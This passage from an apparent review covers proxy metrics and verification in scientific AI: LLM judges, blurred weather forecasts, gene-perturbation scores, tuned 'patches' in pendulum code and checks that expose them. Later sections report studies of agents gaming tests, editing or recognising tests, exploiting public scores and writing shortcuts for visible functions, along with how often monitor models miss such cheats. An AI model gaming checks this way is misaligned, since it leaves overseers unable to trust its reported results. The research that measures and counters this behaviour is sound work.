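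*How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* attributes the common failures to the language models rather than the software around them. The experiment cannot separate their effects because no model ran in more than one program. Six of the eight models ran in Claude Code, and the other two each ran in different software. The systems also shared tasks and a judge, either of which could have produced similar failure rates.

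### Labels made by a model

The judge's instructions may have made the systems look more alike than they were. The judge normally had to list at least 28 problems in each run. If an automatic check rejected its report, the next attempt had to list at least five more problems than the last. The judge therefore had to look for minor faults even in good runs, which would narrow the apparent gap between good and bad systems.

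The comparison with human experts is somewhat reassuring, because the judge reported about 5% fewer failures overall than they did. But the experts had used the same 50 runs to refine the categories, so the comparison was not an independent test. The runs may also have been atypical. If the published agreement figures pool all runs and categories, the judge found about 10 failures per run in this sample, compared with 16 across the full set.

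The judge's errors matter most for rare failures. The same figures imply that the judge reported a given failure in about 4% of the runs that did not have it. If that rate held for grader-fitting, about four in ten grader-fitting labels would be wrong. The real error rate may be lower, because grader-fitting tends to leave evidence in the code, but the paper does not report agreement for each category.

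Judging models may also favour models from their own family. You et al. had two models grade the same runs by Claude Opus 5.5. GPT-5.6 Sol passed 37 of them and Opus 5.5 passed 44. The two judges passed nearly the same number of runs by GPT-6 Astra, so only the Claude judge appeared to favour its own family. In AutoResearchEval, a Claude model judged two other Claude models. One of these, Opus 4.8, had the fewest recorded failures. It may have done the best work, but ruling out favouritism would require a judge from another family.

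A judge that reads only the final paper detects some of these faults little better than chance. Luo and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect their four failures in a set of projects, half of which were faulty. It was right 51% of the time from the paper alone and 74% of the time when it also had the logs and code. With the logs and code, it still wrongly flagged 30% of the sound projects. At these rates, if one project in ten were faulty, checking 100 projects would give about eight correct warnings and 27 false alarms.

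Human review can also correct mistakes in the benchmark. The physicists who read the GPT-6 Astra runs found that nine of the 143 failed runs should have passed. These had been marked as failures mostly because of unclear instructions or overly strict tests. Correcting the nine results raised the pass rate from 14.9% to 20.2%.

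## Prediction models that score well on average error

Many AI systems in science are prediction models rather than agents. They learn from past data to predict, for example, the weather or how a cell will respond when someone switches off a gene. The usual proxy for such a model is its average error, which developers often train it to minimize. This can go wrong even if nobody cheats or adds a patch, because the prediction with the lowest average error may describe something that never happens.

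### Why the best guess can be impossible

Suppose $Y$ is an uncertain quantity with mean $m$, and a model has to predict it with a single number $c$. The error $Y-c$ is the sum of $Y-m$ and $m-c$. Squaring that sum and taking the average gives

$$E[(Y-c)^2] = E[(Y-m)^2] + (m-c)^2.$$

The cross term disappears because $Y-m$ is zero on average. The first term on the right is the variance of $Y$, which no prediction can change, and the second is zero only when $c=m$. The mean therefore has the lowest expected squared error, whatever the distribution of $Y$.

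Suppose the true value is +1 or −1 with equal probability. A prediction of 0 is always off by 1, so its average squared error is 1. A prediction of +1 has a squared error of 0 half the time and 2² = 4 the other half, for an average of 2. So 0, which is certain to be wrong, scores better on squared error than a guess that is right half the time. Absolute error doesn't fix this, because every prediction from −1 to +1 has an average absolute error of 1, so the score gives no reason to prefer a value that can occur.

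Better information reduces the problem. If the inputs show that +1 has a 90% chance, the best prediction moves from 0 to 0.8. The less the inputs determine the outcome, the closer a model trained on squared error keeps its predictions to the average. Further testing with the same score won't expose this, because the compromise is the best answer by that score. The pendulum patch differs in that a test at 120° would expose it.

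### Blurred weather forecasts

Machine-learned weather models predict later states of the atmosphere from its current state, using patterns learned from decades of past weather. Many early models were trained to minimize squared error. *Fixing the Double Penalty in Data-Driven Weather Forecasting* (Subich, Husain and colleagues, 2025) explains that this makes their forecasts too smooth because squared error penalizes a forecast twice for putting a storm of the right strength in the wrong place, once for missing the real storm and once for predicting a storm that isn't there.

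Suppose a storm will raise the wind by 10 metres per second in one square of the forecast map, but the model can't tell which of several squares it will hit. The table gives the expected squared error, summed over the map.

| Forecast | Two possible squares | Four possible squares |
|---|---|---|
| Full-strength storm in one square | 100 | 150 |
| No storm | 100 | 100 |
| Storm's strength spread evenly over the squares | 50 | 75 |

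Suppose a storm is equally likely to hit any one of four grid squares, and forecasts are scored by mean squared error. Forecasting the storm in one square scores worse on average than leaving it out. The best-scoring forecast is slightly stronger wind across all four squares, a pattern that never occurs.

Subich and colleagues derive the general rule. Let the true weather have a standard deviation of 1, and the forecast a standard deviation of $\sigma$ and a correlation of $\rho$ with the truth. The expected squared error is

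$$\sigma^2 + 1 - 2\sigma\rho,$$

which is lowest when $\sigma=\rho$. At a correlation of 0.5, a forecast with realistic variability has an error of 1, no better than predicting the long-term average everywhere, while one with half the natural variability has an error of 0.75. Small features are harder to predict than large ones, especially several days ahead, so they fade the most.

GraphCast, a widely used weather model released in 2023, has grid points a quarter of a degree apart, or about 28 kilometres at the equator. Its effective resolution, roughly the smallest scale at which its forecasts keep a realistic strength, was much coarser, at 1,250 kilometres. Its forecast of winter storm Eunice in February 2022, made three and a half days ahead, was too weak and too smooth.

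Subich and colleagues then changed the training score so that it penalises wrong variability and poor correlation separately. In the example with a correlation of 0.5, the new score is best when the forecast has the natural variability, whereas the old score was best at half of it. After about 26 GPU-days of further training with the new score, GraphCast's effective resolution improved to 160 kilometres, and it predicted the strength of tropical cyclones and extreme surface winds better. The original architecture could therefore produce sharp forecasts, but the old training score had favoured smoother ones.

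Blurring also complicates comparisons between models, since a smoother forecast can have a lower squared error without locating the weather any better. GraphCast's developers allowed for optimal blurring in their tests and found that its advantage over the leading physics-based forecast did not come from smoothing alone. So GraphCast had real skill, but its error score also rewarded blurring, which forecasters don't want.

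### Scoring a range of forecasts

Instead of one forecast, a model can produce an ensemble, a set of different forecasts that represents the range of possible weather. A common score for ensembles is the continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS. Lang, Leutbecher and Hatfield (2026), in *On the sensitivity of machine-learned probabilistic weather forecast models*, give it for $M$ forecasts $x^{(1)},\dots,x^{(M)}$ and a true value $y$ as

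$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m}\left|x^{(m)}-y\right| - \frac{1}{2M^2}\sum_{m}\sum_{\ell}\left|x^{(m)}-x^{(\ell)}\right|.$$

The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) is the average distance from the forecasts to the truth, minus half the average distance between pairs of forecasts. Lower scores are better, so an ensemble gets credit for forecasts that differ from each other. If the truth is +1 or −1 with equal chance, an ensemble of zeros scores 1. A large ensemble with half its members at +1 and half at −1 scores 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, so the better score goes to the ensemble that contains only values that can occur.

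By November 2026 ensemble models were scoring very well on CRPS. *Sonny-ENS* (2026) describes one that had a lower CRPS than ENS, a leading physics-based ensemble, in 96% of 570 combinations of weather variable and forecast length for 2022. The average improvement was 8.3% on the main targets, with 16.8% for temperature near the ground and 4.2% for wind. FGN, which Lang and colleagues list among the models trained on CRPS, scored 6.3% better than Sonny-ENS. When Sonny-ENS started from an operational estimate of the atmosphere instead of ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather, its scores were 9–14% worse for the first day, but the difference was under 1.5% after day 10.

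CRPS can also miss unrealistic patterns across places, because developers usually apply it to each place separately. For example, two neighbouring towns might always be either both warm (+1) or both cold (−1). An ensemble that draws each town's weather independently scores 0.5 in each town, the same as a correct ensemble, even though half of its members show one town warm and the other cold, which never happens. The energy score, which evaluates both towns together, gives the correct ensemble 0.50 and the independent one a worse 0.60.

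Lang and colleagues found that training AIFS-CRPS, a weather model from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, on the energy score instead of CRPS produced broadly similar skill on standard measures. In a separate set of 12 experiments, any training score that explicitly accounted for the size of weather features made the forecasts more realistic. *A multi-scale loss formulation for learning a probabilistic model* (2025) found that training on such a score controlled small-scale variability better with no loss of skill. Forecasts with similar standard skill scores can therefore differ in realism, so anyone who needs realistic maps has to check for it separately.

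### Predicting how cells respond to gene changes

Biologists can switch genes off or turn them up in thousands of cells and measure how active every other gene becomes. They want models to predict the results, because there are too many combinations of genes and cell types to test. For this purpose, several research groups have built foundation models, which are large neural networks first trained on data from millions of cells.

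Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025), in *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*, compared five foundation models and two other deep-learning models with deliberately simple baselines. In one dataset, the activity of 100 genes was increased individually and that of 124 gene pairs was increased together. The models were trained on all the single-gene changes and half the pairs, then predicted the other half. The "additive" baseline predicted each pair's effect by adding its two single-gene effects on a logarithmic scale. All seven models had substantially larger errors than this baseline.

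Adding the separate effects of two genes cannot predict surprises, such as a pair that has a much weaker effect together than separately. The models might have been useful for these surprising pairs, but none identified them better than a baseline that predicts no change. For single genes whose changes were not in the training data, no model consistently predicted better than the average of all the changes in that data.

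For most genes, three of the models also predicted about the same activity whichever gene had been changed, and the predictions of two others varied much less than the real data. Squared error encourages this when a model can't tell the effects of different changes apart. Mejia, Miller and colleagues (2025), in *Diversity by Design*, tested this explanation by retraining one model, GEARS, with a score that gives more weight to the genes that respond to each change. The retrained model's predictions were more varied and more accurate.

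Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues asked the models' developers to check the study's code, so they are less likely to have run the models badly. But the study used only four datasets, all from cancer cell lines. The task isn't hopeless, because they also found that learning from other gene-change experiments consistently improved predictions.

### A correlation of 0.977 that predicts almost nothing

Some models had looked much better because their developers measured the correlation between predicted and observed gene activity. Most genes hardly respond to any one perturbation, and some genes are always far more active than others. Suppose the responses have 5% as much variance as these baseline differences and are uncorrelated with them. A prediction of no response then has a correlation of 1/√1.05, or 0.976, with the observed activity.

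In *The Delta Gap*, Gao (2026) tested GEARS, a model that predicts gene activity, on 509 genetic changes it had not seen. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.977 with the measurements. When Gao subtracted the activity of untreated cells from both, leaving only the change in activity, the correlation fell to 0.076. Predicting the average change every time gave 0.267. Gao then retrained GEARS to match the changes in activity, which raised its correlation to 0.179. This was still lower than the average's correlation, but the retrained model predicted the direction of change correctly for 68% of genes, against 57% for the average.

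If the procedure itself stresses every treated cell, a model can also score well on the correlation of changes by predicting that shared stress response. Mejia and colleagues remove this advantage by measuring each change from the average of all treated cells instead of from untreated ones, so predicting that average earns no credit. Huber and Ahlmann-Eltze (2025), in *Benchmarking perturbation predictions*, cite Goodhart's law and list a drawback for each of six measures. For the measure Mejia and colleagues use, the drawback is that it is unclear what a good baseline would be.

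Researchers now dispute whether deep learning performs worse than simple baselines. Miller and colleagues argue in *Deep Learning-Based Genetic Perturbation Models Do Outperform Uninformative Baselines on Well-Calibrated Metrics* that the poor results came mostly from poor metrics. They tested whether each of 13 metrics, across 14 datasets, could distinguish a prediction known to be good from one known to be uninformative. On the metrics that could, the deep-learning models beat the average and linear baselines. This is a fair way to choose a metric because it doesn't depend on which model wins, but it doesn't support the claims that relied on plain correlation.

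*Where Simple Baselines Fail* offers a way to reconcile these results. Across nine datasets, simple rules nearly solved about 40% of the evaluations but did poorly on about 30%. Deep-learning models did better on that 30%, where they identified which genes respond and in which direction, but not by how much. Averaging over all the cases hid this gain. An average can therefore understate a model's performance as well as overstate it, and a biologist who cares about unusual responses would learn little from it either way.

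### Scaled predictions in the Virtual Cell Challenge

In 2025 the Arc Institute ran a contest to predict how human stem cells respond when researchers turn down single genes. *PRiMeFlow* (Yan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a dataset of 300 gene changes, with 150 for training, 50 for a public leaderboard and 100 for the final ranking. More than 1,200 teams took part in the contest.

The contest used three scores. The first was the average absolute error across all genes, and the second measured whether a model correctly identified which genes responded. The third, the discrimination score, ranked how close each prediction was to the true effect of its own gene change, compared with the true effects of all the other gene changes. According to Arc Institute's *Virtual Cell Challenge 2025 Wrap-Up*, almost every model did worse than the baseline on absolute error. Doing worse than the baseline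 carried no extra penalty, so teams could ignore this score and concentrate on the other two.

That made it possible to exploit the discrimination score, which measures distance by adding up the differences for each gene. Suppose there are only two genes, change A has a true effect of (4, 0), change B has a true effect of (0, 1), and a model predicts (1, 0) for change A. The prediction points in the right direction, but it is 3 away from A and only 2 away from B, so it counts as a mismatch. If the prediction is multiplied by 5, it is 1 away from A and 6 away from B, so it counts as a match. If it is multiplied by 100 instead, it still matches, although the predicted effect is now 25 times too large.

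The third-placed team scaled its predictions by a factor chosen on the training data to raise the perturbation discrimination score. The team's own analysis, *Effects of Distance Metrics and Scaling on the Perturbation Discrimination Score* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), shows that the score rises sharply with the factor and then levels off. Liu, Zhang and colleagues deny that this is "hacking". They argue that scaling lets the score reflect the direction of the effect, which is more reproducible, whereas the overall size depends heavily on how researchers process the data. In support, they report that predictions copied from another cell type scored barely above chance by the contest's distance but about 0.8, where 1 is perfect, when only direction counted.

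The defence is partly reasonable, because the predictions did contain real information and the team disclosed the scaling. But the scaling factor adds no biological knowledge, and the scaled predictions could badly mislead anyone who reads them as expected effect sizes. *How did we get a regression model to the top* (2025), by the company Turbine, whose simple regression model came 15th, likewise says that teams scaled their predictions to improve their scores without necessarily making the predictions more biologically correct.

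There is less support for the stronger claim that transformed random data sometimes outscored the top models in the Virtual Cell Challenge. *Arc Virtual Cell Challenge part 2* (gmdbioinformatics, 2025) relays reports of this from the contest's chat forum. Arc Institute does not report it, and says that teams still needed real biological signal to reach the top of the leaderboard.

The organisers responded with an extra prize for the best average rank across seven measures, which Yan and colleagues' team won. For 2026 they also changed the main contest, and its final ranking now combines six measures. Arc Institute's *The 2026 Virtual Cell Challenge* (2026) says that a narrow scoring function encourages teams to optimise the metric instead of the biology. Models must also predict responses in cell types for which they have no data on the effects of gene changes. This second change is probably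 more important, because a team can still tune its predictions to a combination of six scores.

### Accurate orbits without Newton's law

A better metric could at least reveal the weakness in these cases, but a model can also predict very accurately without having learned the law behind its data. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a neural network on simulated solar systems until it predicted the planets' positions well. They then trained it a little further to output the force on a planet, and searched for a formula that reproduced those outputs. The formula should have been Newton's law of gravity, in which the force is proportional to the product of the two masses and falls with the square of the distance. The formulas they found did not resemble this law and changed from one sample of solar systems to another.

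A planet on a fixed ellipse keeps retracing its path, so a network can extend the path from its shape and timing, much as Kepler described orbits before Newton explained them by a force. The network would be accurate for solar systems like those in its training data, but there would be no reason to expect it to be right about a rocket firing its engine.

The experiment tests what the network uses after a little training on a new task, so it doesn't prove that the network contains no trace of Newton's law. Different training might bring out more. But the accuracy of the predicted orbits wasn't evidence that the network had learned the force. Weston and colleagues found something similar with heated plates, where several models predicted a hidden measurement but got the conductivity wrong.

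Other standard checks can miss the problem too. *What Do Learned Models Measure?* (2026) compares two models with similar errors on familiar and later data, similarly reliable uncertainty ranges, and similar tolerance of noise. None of these checks tests whether the two models measure the same underlying quantity.

### One problem that dominated an average of six

Averaging over tasks can also mislead people about an agent's work. In one task described in *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch*, the agent had to work backwards from observations of six physical systems to the numbers in their equations. Its score was the average improvement over a reference method, where a positive number means it beat the reference. After four attempts the average was

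$$\frac{0.93+0.50+0.50+0.38-2.38-12.1}{6} = -2.03.$$

The agent beat the reference on four of the six problems, and its median improvement was +0.44. The average improvement was −2.03 because of one large loss, a −12.1 on a problem about fluid seeping through a porous material. The average alone would suggest that the agent generally did much worse than the reference.

The agent correctly identified this problem as the dominant one. It made one more attempt at it, failed, and concluded that there was too little data to do better. It then spent its remaining effort on a problem it had already won, raising that score from 0.38 to 0.79. This raised the average by only 0.07, to −1.96, whereas halving the worst loss would have raised it by 1.0.

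If the data were too limited, giving up on the worst problem was sensible, but one failed attempt is weak evidence of that, and earlier attempts had already cut the loss from 56.5 to 12.1. The agent also overlooked an easier target. It wrote in its log that it had beaten the reference on five problems, so it had counted the −2.38 result as a win. Matching the reference on that problem would have raised the average by 0.40, about six times what the agent gained.

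The agent neglected the changes that would have raised the average most, so pursuit of the average didn't distort this work as it did the blurred forecasts. The target was to recover the right numbers for all six systems, and neither the mean nor the median describes that well. Reporting the six scores separately would have shown the four wins and the two failures.

### When an average is the right target

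Some people need the expected value, which is what minimizing squared error aims to provide. Suppose each day brings either no rain or 10 millimetres, with equal chance. A forecast of 5 millimetres is wrong every day, but a reservoir manager who adds it up over 100 days gets 500 millimetres, the correct expected total. If the days are independent, the actual total will usually be within about 50 millimetres of that. The forecast doesn't help someone deciding whether to hold a wedding outdoors, who needs to know that the chance of rain is 50%.

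The average also has to be of the right quantity. Below its maximum output, a wind turbine's power rises roughly with the cube of the wind speed. If wind speeds of 5 and 15 metres per second are equally likely, the average speed is 10, and its cube is 1,000. But the average of the two cubes is 1,750, so an operator who calculates power from the average speed would expect far too little power. An ensemble lets the operator avoid this error by calculating the power for each forecast and then averaging the results.

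In cell biology, the average response is useful for learning what the experimental procedure does to cells in general. But a drug developer choosing which of 100 genes to target needs to know how their effects differ, and a model that predicts the same average for every gene ranks all 100 equally.

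## Checks that separate a correct result from a fitted one

The constant factor of 1.073 in the pendulum code is easy to detect because it gives the wrong period for small swings. The other formula tuned to the 60° test, $T_0(1 + 0.0667\,\theta_0^2)$ with the amplitude $\theta_0$ in radians, is harder to catch. It becomes a calibrated patch if an agent presents it as the formula for the period of any pendulum at any amplitude. The table shows how the two patches perform on several checks with a tolerance of 1%.

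| Check | Constant factor 1.073 | Factor 1 + 0.0667θ₀² |
|---|---|---|
| Double the mass: same period | Passes | Passes |
| Quadruple the length: twice the period | Passes | Passes |
| Start on the left instead of the right: same period | Passes | Passes |
| Shrink the swing to almost nothing: period approaches $T_0$ | Fails, 7.3% high | Passes |
| Compare with the true period at 90° | Fails, 9.1% low | Fails, 1.3% low |
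| Compare with the true period at 120° | Fails, 21.8% low | Fails, 5.8% low |
| Approach 180°: period grows without limit | Fails, stays at 1.073 $T_0$ | Fails, stops at 1.66 $T_0$ |

### Varied inputs, limits and symmetries

How much an extra test reveals depends on which amplitude it uses. The second patch stays within 1% of the true period up to about 85°, so ten amplitudes picked at random between 0° and 90° have a 60% chance of all passing. Both patches fail a single test at 120°, so it makes sense to test the extremes of the range that users need before adding more points in the middle. A stricter tolerance also helps, since at 0.1% the second patch already fails at 45°.

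Each new test point requires a correct answer for comparison. CLASS-PT can supply one in about a second, but getting one for a new material may take months of laboratory work. Eulig's regime-shift check takes less work in such cases because it requires only the direction of an effect under new conditions.

Theory gives the correct answer in a limiting case, so checking one requires no reference code. People tend to check the easy limit, here a tiny swing, and the second patch passes it. The opposite limit, where the amplitude approaches 180°, is more revealing. The true period grows without bound there because a pendulum balanced exactly upright never swings back. Neither patch reproduces this growth, and no formula with a fixed number of powers of $\theta_0$ could.

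A tester can also check how the code approaches a limit. At 10°, the second patch gives a period only about 0.01% too long, but the amount it adds to $T_0$ is 6.5% too large, so comparing only that amount would expose the wrong coefficient. This comparison needs a very precise reference because the added amount is just 0.2% of the period.

The mass test catches neither patch. A pendulum's period doesn't depend on its mass, and neither formula contains the mass, so both pass, and would still pass if multiplied by 5. The test can catch other mistakes, such as a stray mass left in the formula. But like tests on pendulums of different lengths, it leaves out the amplitude, which the missing physics depends on. The left-right check does involve the amplitude, and it would catch a factor that grows in proportion to the signed angle, since the periods for releases at +60° and −60° would differ. It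 misses both patches because they give the same period on both sides.

Conservation checks have a similar weakness. A frictionless pendulum's total energy stays constant. A program that replaces $\sin\theta$ with $\theta$ conserves the energy of that simplified pendulum perfectly but gives a period 6.8% too short at an amplitude of 60°. After every code change, Weston and colleagues check that the heat entering in their heat simulators equals the heat stored plus the heat lost, to one part in a billion. A simulator that omits a glued joint can pass this check and still lead an agent to a conductivity 12% too low. Conservation checks are better at finding programs that create or lose a quantity that should be conserved, like the simulated motor in Frochte and Schmidt's study, which delivered more energy than it took in.

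### Convergence tests and manufactured solutions

Most simulations advance in small steps of time or space, and their errors shrink with the step size at a rate that theory predicts. Halving the step should divide the error by about four in a second-order method and by about two in a first-order method. A convergence test runs the program at several step sizes and checks whether the error shrinks at the predicted rate. Weston and colleagues accept a measured order in time within 0.25 of the theoretical one, so halving the time step in a second-order method has to cut the error by a factor between 3.4 and 4.8.

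If no exact answer is available, the tester can compare the runs with one another in a self-convergence test. This only shows that the program is settling on some answer. Suppose an agent multiplies every simulated period by 1.073. The differences between runs all grow by 7.3%, but their ratios stay the same, so the program still passes.

The method of manufactured solutions supplies an exact answer by building the problem backwards. The tester chooses an answer, works out which problem it solves, and gives that problem to the program. Take a pendulum whose length makes $g/L$ equal to 1, so that its motion follows

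$$\frac{d^2\theta}{dt^2} = -\sin\theta + s(t),$$

where $s(t)$ is an extra push that the tester controls. The tester chooses the answer $\theta = \cos t$, a swing out to 1 radian or 57°. A free pendulum doesn't move like this, but substituting the answer into the equation gives the push that would make it do so:

$$s(t) = \sin(\cos t) - \cos t.$$

At the start, the push is 0.841 − 1 = −0.159. A correct program computes an acceleration of −0.841 − 0.159 = −1, which matches the chosen answer, $\cos t$. A program that uses $\theta$ instead of $\sin\theta$ computes −1 − 0.159 = −1.159, which is 16% too strong, so its output departs from $\cos t$.

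*Verification of BOUT++ by the Method of Manufactured Solutions* (2016), about a plasma simulation program, explains that the method works even for equations that nobody can solve exactly. This matters because known exact solutions cover only a small part of what such programs do, as *Code-Verification Techniques for Hypersonic Reacting Flows in Thermochemical Nonequilibrium* (2020) notes. The chosen solution should vary smoothly and have mostly nonzero derivatives, because a term that acts on a zero derivative contributes nothing, even if its coefficient is wrong. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Physics* (2026) reports using manufactured solutions because they detect sign errors and mistakes in how neighbouring grid points are combined, which self-convergence tests can't.

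The strictest version of this check combines the two methods and requires the error against the chosen answer to fall at the theoretical rate. The program in *Development of Anisotropic Magnetized Viscosity for Magnetized Liner Inertial Fusion Simulations* (2026) is second-order in space but first-order in time, so a tester would have to halve the grid spacing and quarter the time step to see the total error fall by a factor of four.

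These checks test whether a program solves its equations correctly, but the equations themselves may be wrong. If the tester also believed that the pull is proportional to $\theta$, the push needed for $\cos t$ would be zero, and the faulty program would return exactly $\cos t$. *Your Simulation Runs but Solves the Wrong Physics* (2026) points out that traditional verification assumes the equations are right, which is risky when a language model wrote them. *MOOSEnger* (2026), which describes an agent that sets up physics simulations, therefore uses ten manufactured problems to score numerical accuracy separately from whether the setup matches the problem the user asked for.

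The method of manufactured solutions also requires a program that solves an equation and can accept an added term. A pendulum code that only evaluates a formula for the period can't accept one, so the method can't test either patch in its present form.

### Removing, refitting and deriving a number

The checks so far treat the code as a whole, but each tuned number can also be examined separately. The quickest way is to remove it and see what changes, as happened with Nguyen's factor of 0.27. Setting 1.073 back to 1 makes the 60° test fail but reduces the error at 10° from 7.1% to 0.2%. A number that helps at the test point and does harm elsewhere is suspicious. Removal doesn't expose the second patch, 0.0667, because setting it to zero makes the code worse at every amplitude in the table, as removing a correct coefficient would.

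Refitting does. The tester tunes the number again under different conditions and sees whether it comes out the same.

| Amplitude used for tuning | Constant factor | Coefficient of θ₀² |
|---|---|---|
| 30° | 1.017 | 0.0635 |
| 60° | 1.073 | 0.0667 |
| 90° | 1.180 | 0.0731 |
| 120° | 1.373 | 0.0850 |

Both numbers vary, so neither is a constant of nature. The coefficient converges to a definite value as the swing gets smaller, which suggests that it approximates a real quantity.

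A derivation shows what that something is. For moderate angles, $\sin\theta$ is close to $\theta - \theta^3/6$. If the pendulum swings roughly as $\theta_0\cos\omega t$, the cubed term contains $\cos^3\omega t$, which equals $\tfrac34\cos\omega t$ plus a faster oscillation that has no effect at this level of accuracy. The pull is therefore weaker than $\theta$ by a factor of $1-\theta_0^2/8$. The frequency goes with the square root of the pull, so

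$$\omega \approx \sqrt{g/L}\left(1 - \frac{\theta_0^2}{16}\right), \qquad T \approx T_0\left(1 + \frac{\theta_0^2}{16}\right).$$

An agent required to derive every parameter in writing would have to explain why its code contains 0.0667 instead of 1/16, when the real reason is that it tuned the number to fit the 60° test.

This takes an expert's time. The written derivation also needs checking, because Schwartz's agent produced verification documents with invented coefficients. Some of the bookkeeping can be automated. Reed and colleagues recommend recording whether each number comes from the literature, the user, a measurement, a simulation or a derivation, along with the version of the code that produced it. A coefficient with no recorded source is then easy to spot, though one labelled "derived" may still have been fitted. Reed and colleagues have not yet measured how much their system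 improves results.

### Hiding the answer from the worker

A person or agent can only tune a number to match a target they can see. For this reason, physicists have long used blind analysis, in which they hide the result from themselves until they have settled the method. Suppose students measure the strength of gravity with a pendulum and expect 9.81 metres per second squared. They look for a mistake if they get 9.6 but stop looking if they get 9.81. To prevent this, a colleague can add the same secret number to every result. The students can still see whether their runs agree with one another, but not whether they agree with the textbook. Once the students have settled the analysis, the colleague reveals the secret number, and they subtract it and report the result, whatever it is.

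Blinding an analysis only stops people from tuning it towards the answer they expect. Students who measure g with a pendulum and apply the small-swing formula to 60° swings will get 8.52 m/s² instead of about 9.8, whether or not the analysis is blind.

Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues (2026), in *Read the Paper, Write the Code*, applied the same principle to AI agents. They used 48 economics and political science papers whose results a replication institute had already reproduced with the original code. Language models described each paper's methods without its findings and copied the layout of its tables with every number blank. The agent received the description, the empty tables and the original data, and had to write programs to fill in the tables. It could not see the paper or the original code. A program then compared each cell with the published value. In early versions of the system,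 agents could see the published results and often copied them.

The best of seven combinations of model and software was GPT-5.4 in OpenCode, an open-source program for running agents. It got the correct sign for 91% of regression coefficients, which measure how an outcome changes with some factor. The worst combination, which used the same model in different software, got 75%. Always guessing "positive" would have got 68%. More than 80% of the best combination's coefficients were within 1.96 standard errors (the usual allowance for sampling error) of the published ones. These figures exclude coefficients the agents never produced, which made up 14% of the total for the best combination.

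The originals stayed on the same machine, so Kohler and colleagues searched the logs for forbidden files and had another model look for results typed into the code instead of computed. The audit found 293 runs clean, and the other 42 received lower grades on average.

A match under these conditions is good evidence that the data and the described method lead to the published number. It doesn't show that the number is accurate, because the agent used the same data and method and any flaw in either would carry over, so testing its accuracy requires new data.

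A mismatch is harder to interpret. When Kohler and colleagues reran two of the agents on 20 papers, 25% to 32% of the coefficients differed between runs by more than 1.96 times the original standard error. Many other mismatches came from gaps in the papers. One paper, for example, didn't say that its dataset coded Democrats as 200, and one agent assumed 100. A different answer from a single recomputation is therefore a reason to look closer, but it doesn't establish that the original result is wrong.

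### What agents do when they can see the tests

Hiding the tests has a similar effect on software tasks. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) gave models tests that contradicted the instructions, so a model could pass only by taking a shortcut. In one task, the correct count was 2 but the altered test required 3. GPT-5 passed 54% of the impossible tasks in one set of real software problems when it could read and edit the tests. When the tests were hidden, successful cheating fell almost to zero for the models tested.

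Part of that fall was automatic, since an agent can hardly produce a wrong answer that it has never seen. Hiding the tests removes the opportunity to cheat, so the result is little evidence of how inclined agents are to do it. Letting agents read but not edit the tests stopped the cruder cheats, though agents could still write code that recognised a particular test. Giving agents a way to stop and report a faulty task also worked well for GPT-5, whose cheating rate fell from 54% to 9%, but much less well for Claude Opus 4.1. These rates describe models that are now well out of date.

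Hiding tests has a drawback, because agents also use them honestly. Zhong and colleagues found that it lowered performance on the ordinary versions of the tasks. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) measured the effect for two newer models, GPT-5.6 and Fable 5, on a long series of changes to the same software. Seeing the tests for earlier changes raised their scores by 4–5 percentage points. From those tests, the models could tell when they had broken something that used to work, and which names and conventions later code would rely on.

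A reasonable compromise is to show some tests and hide others. *OWE-Bench* (2026) graded 14 models on long engineering tasks with hidden checks and found attempts to exploit the scoring in 38 of 2,912 trials (1.3%). One model, Argon, wrote shortcuts for the publicly visible functions, but these shortcuts failed the hidden checks. Tampering with the grader never raised a score, because grading ran on a separate clean copy of the code. Human review was still necessary alongside the hidden checks, since eight other attempts earned some credit until reviewers found them and set their scores to zero.

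### When a check becomes a target

Under Goodhart's law, a check can become unreliable once agents optimize for it. In *Chasing the Public Score*, Chen, Lau and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 to predict a yes-or-no fact about people in census data. The agents had 600 training examples and another 200, with answers, that were used to compute a public score. Each round, a simulated user reported that score and asked for a better one. In all ten runs, the public score reached 100% because the agents used the public answers as a shortcut, while accuracy on 200 hidden examples stayed near 81%.

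In a larger benchmark with 13 models and 34 tasks, Chen and colleagues found the same behaviour in 403 of 1,326 runs. The models that did best on the hidden data also tended to exploit the public score more. When users were more insistent, the first exploit came at round 4 on average, instead of round 20. In another comparison, an explicit instruction not to exploit the score cut the share of runs that did so from 100% to 8.3%.

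That instruction worked much better than Nguyen's rule against fudge factors or Weston and colleagues' advice about flawed simulators. A likely reason is that an agent can easily tell when it is copying answers, but recognising a fudge factor or a biased fit takes judgement that the agent lacked.

Adding the hidden test to the visible ones doesn't solve the problem for good. Suppose the tester, having caught the second patch at 120°, adds that amplitude to the test suite. The agent can add another term and tune both coefficients:

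$$1 + 0.0606\,\theta_0^2 + 0.00555\,\theta_0^4.$$

The formula passes at 60° and 120° and is only 0.3% high at 90°, but it is still 4.9% low at 150° and 19% low at 170°. Adding the new test made the code accurate over a much wider range, but that test can no longer show whether the formula is right. The tester needs a fresh check, such as the limit at 180°, or a requirement that tuning can't meet, such as a derivation.

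### Can a second model do the checking?

Having another model do these checks would save expert attention, the scarcest resource in most of them, but the model may miss cheats. When Zhong and colleagues tested monitoring models on known cheats, the models caught 86–89% in short programming puzzles but only 42–65% in larger software projects, which resemble scientific code more closely.

Models are also better at noticing a problem than at explaining it. Kohler and colleagues had GPT-5.4 find and explain the differences between agents' programs and the original ones. Human reviewers checked 53 of these differences and agreed that 49 were real. They confirmed the stated cause for only 33 of the 49 and were unsure about another ten. When Claude Opus 4.6 assigned causes to a larger set of differences, it attributed 45% to the agent, compared with 33% for GPT-5.4.

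A model that reviews its own code is an even weaker check, because whatever led it to write a wrong equation may also lead it to approve that equation. *Your Simulation Runs but Solves the Wrong Physics* avoids this by having an ordinary program extract the equations from the simulation code, compare them with the intended ones, and list any missing or extra terms. The model then works from that list. Reed and colleagues recommend checking with separate agents that don't see the first agent's reasoning and preferably use a different model.

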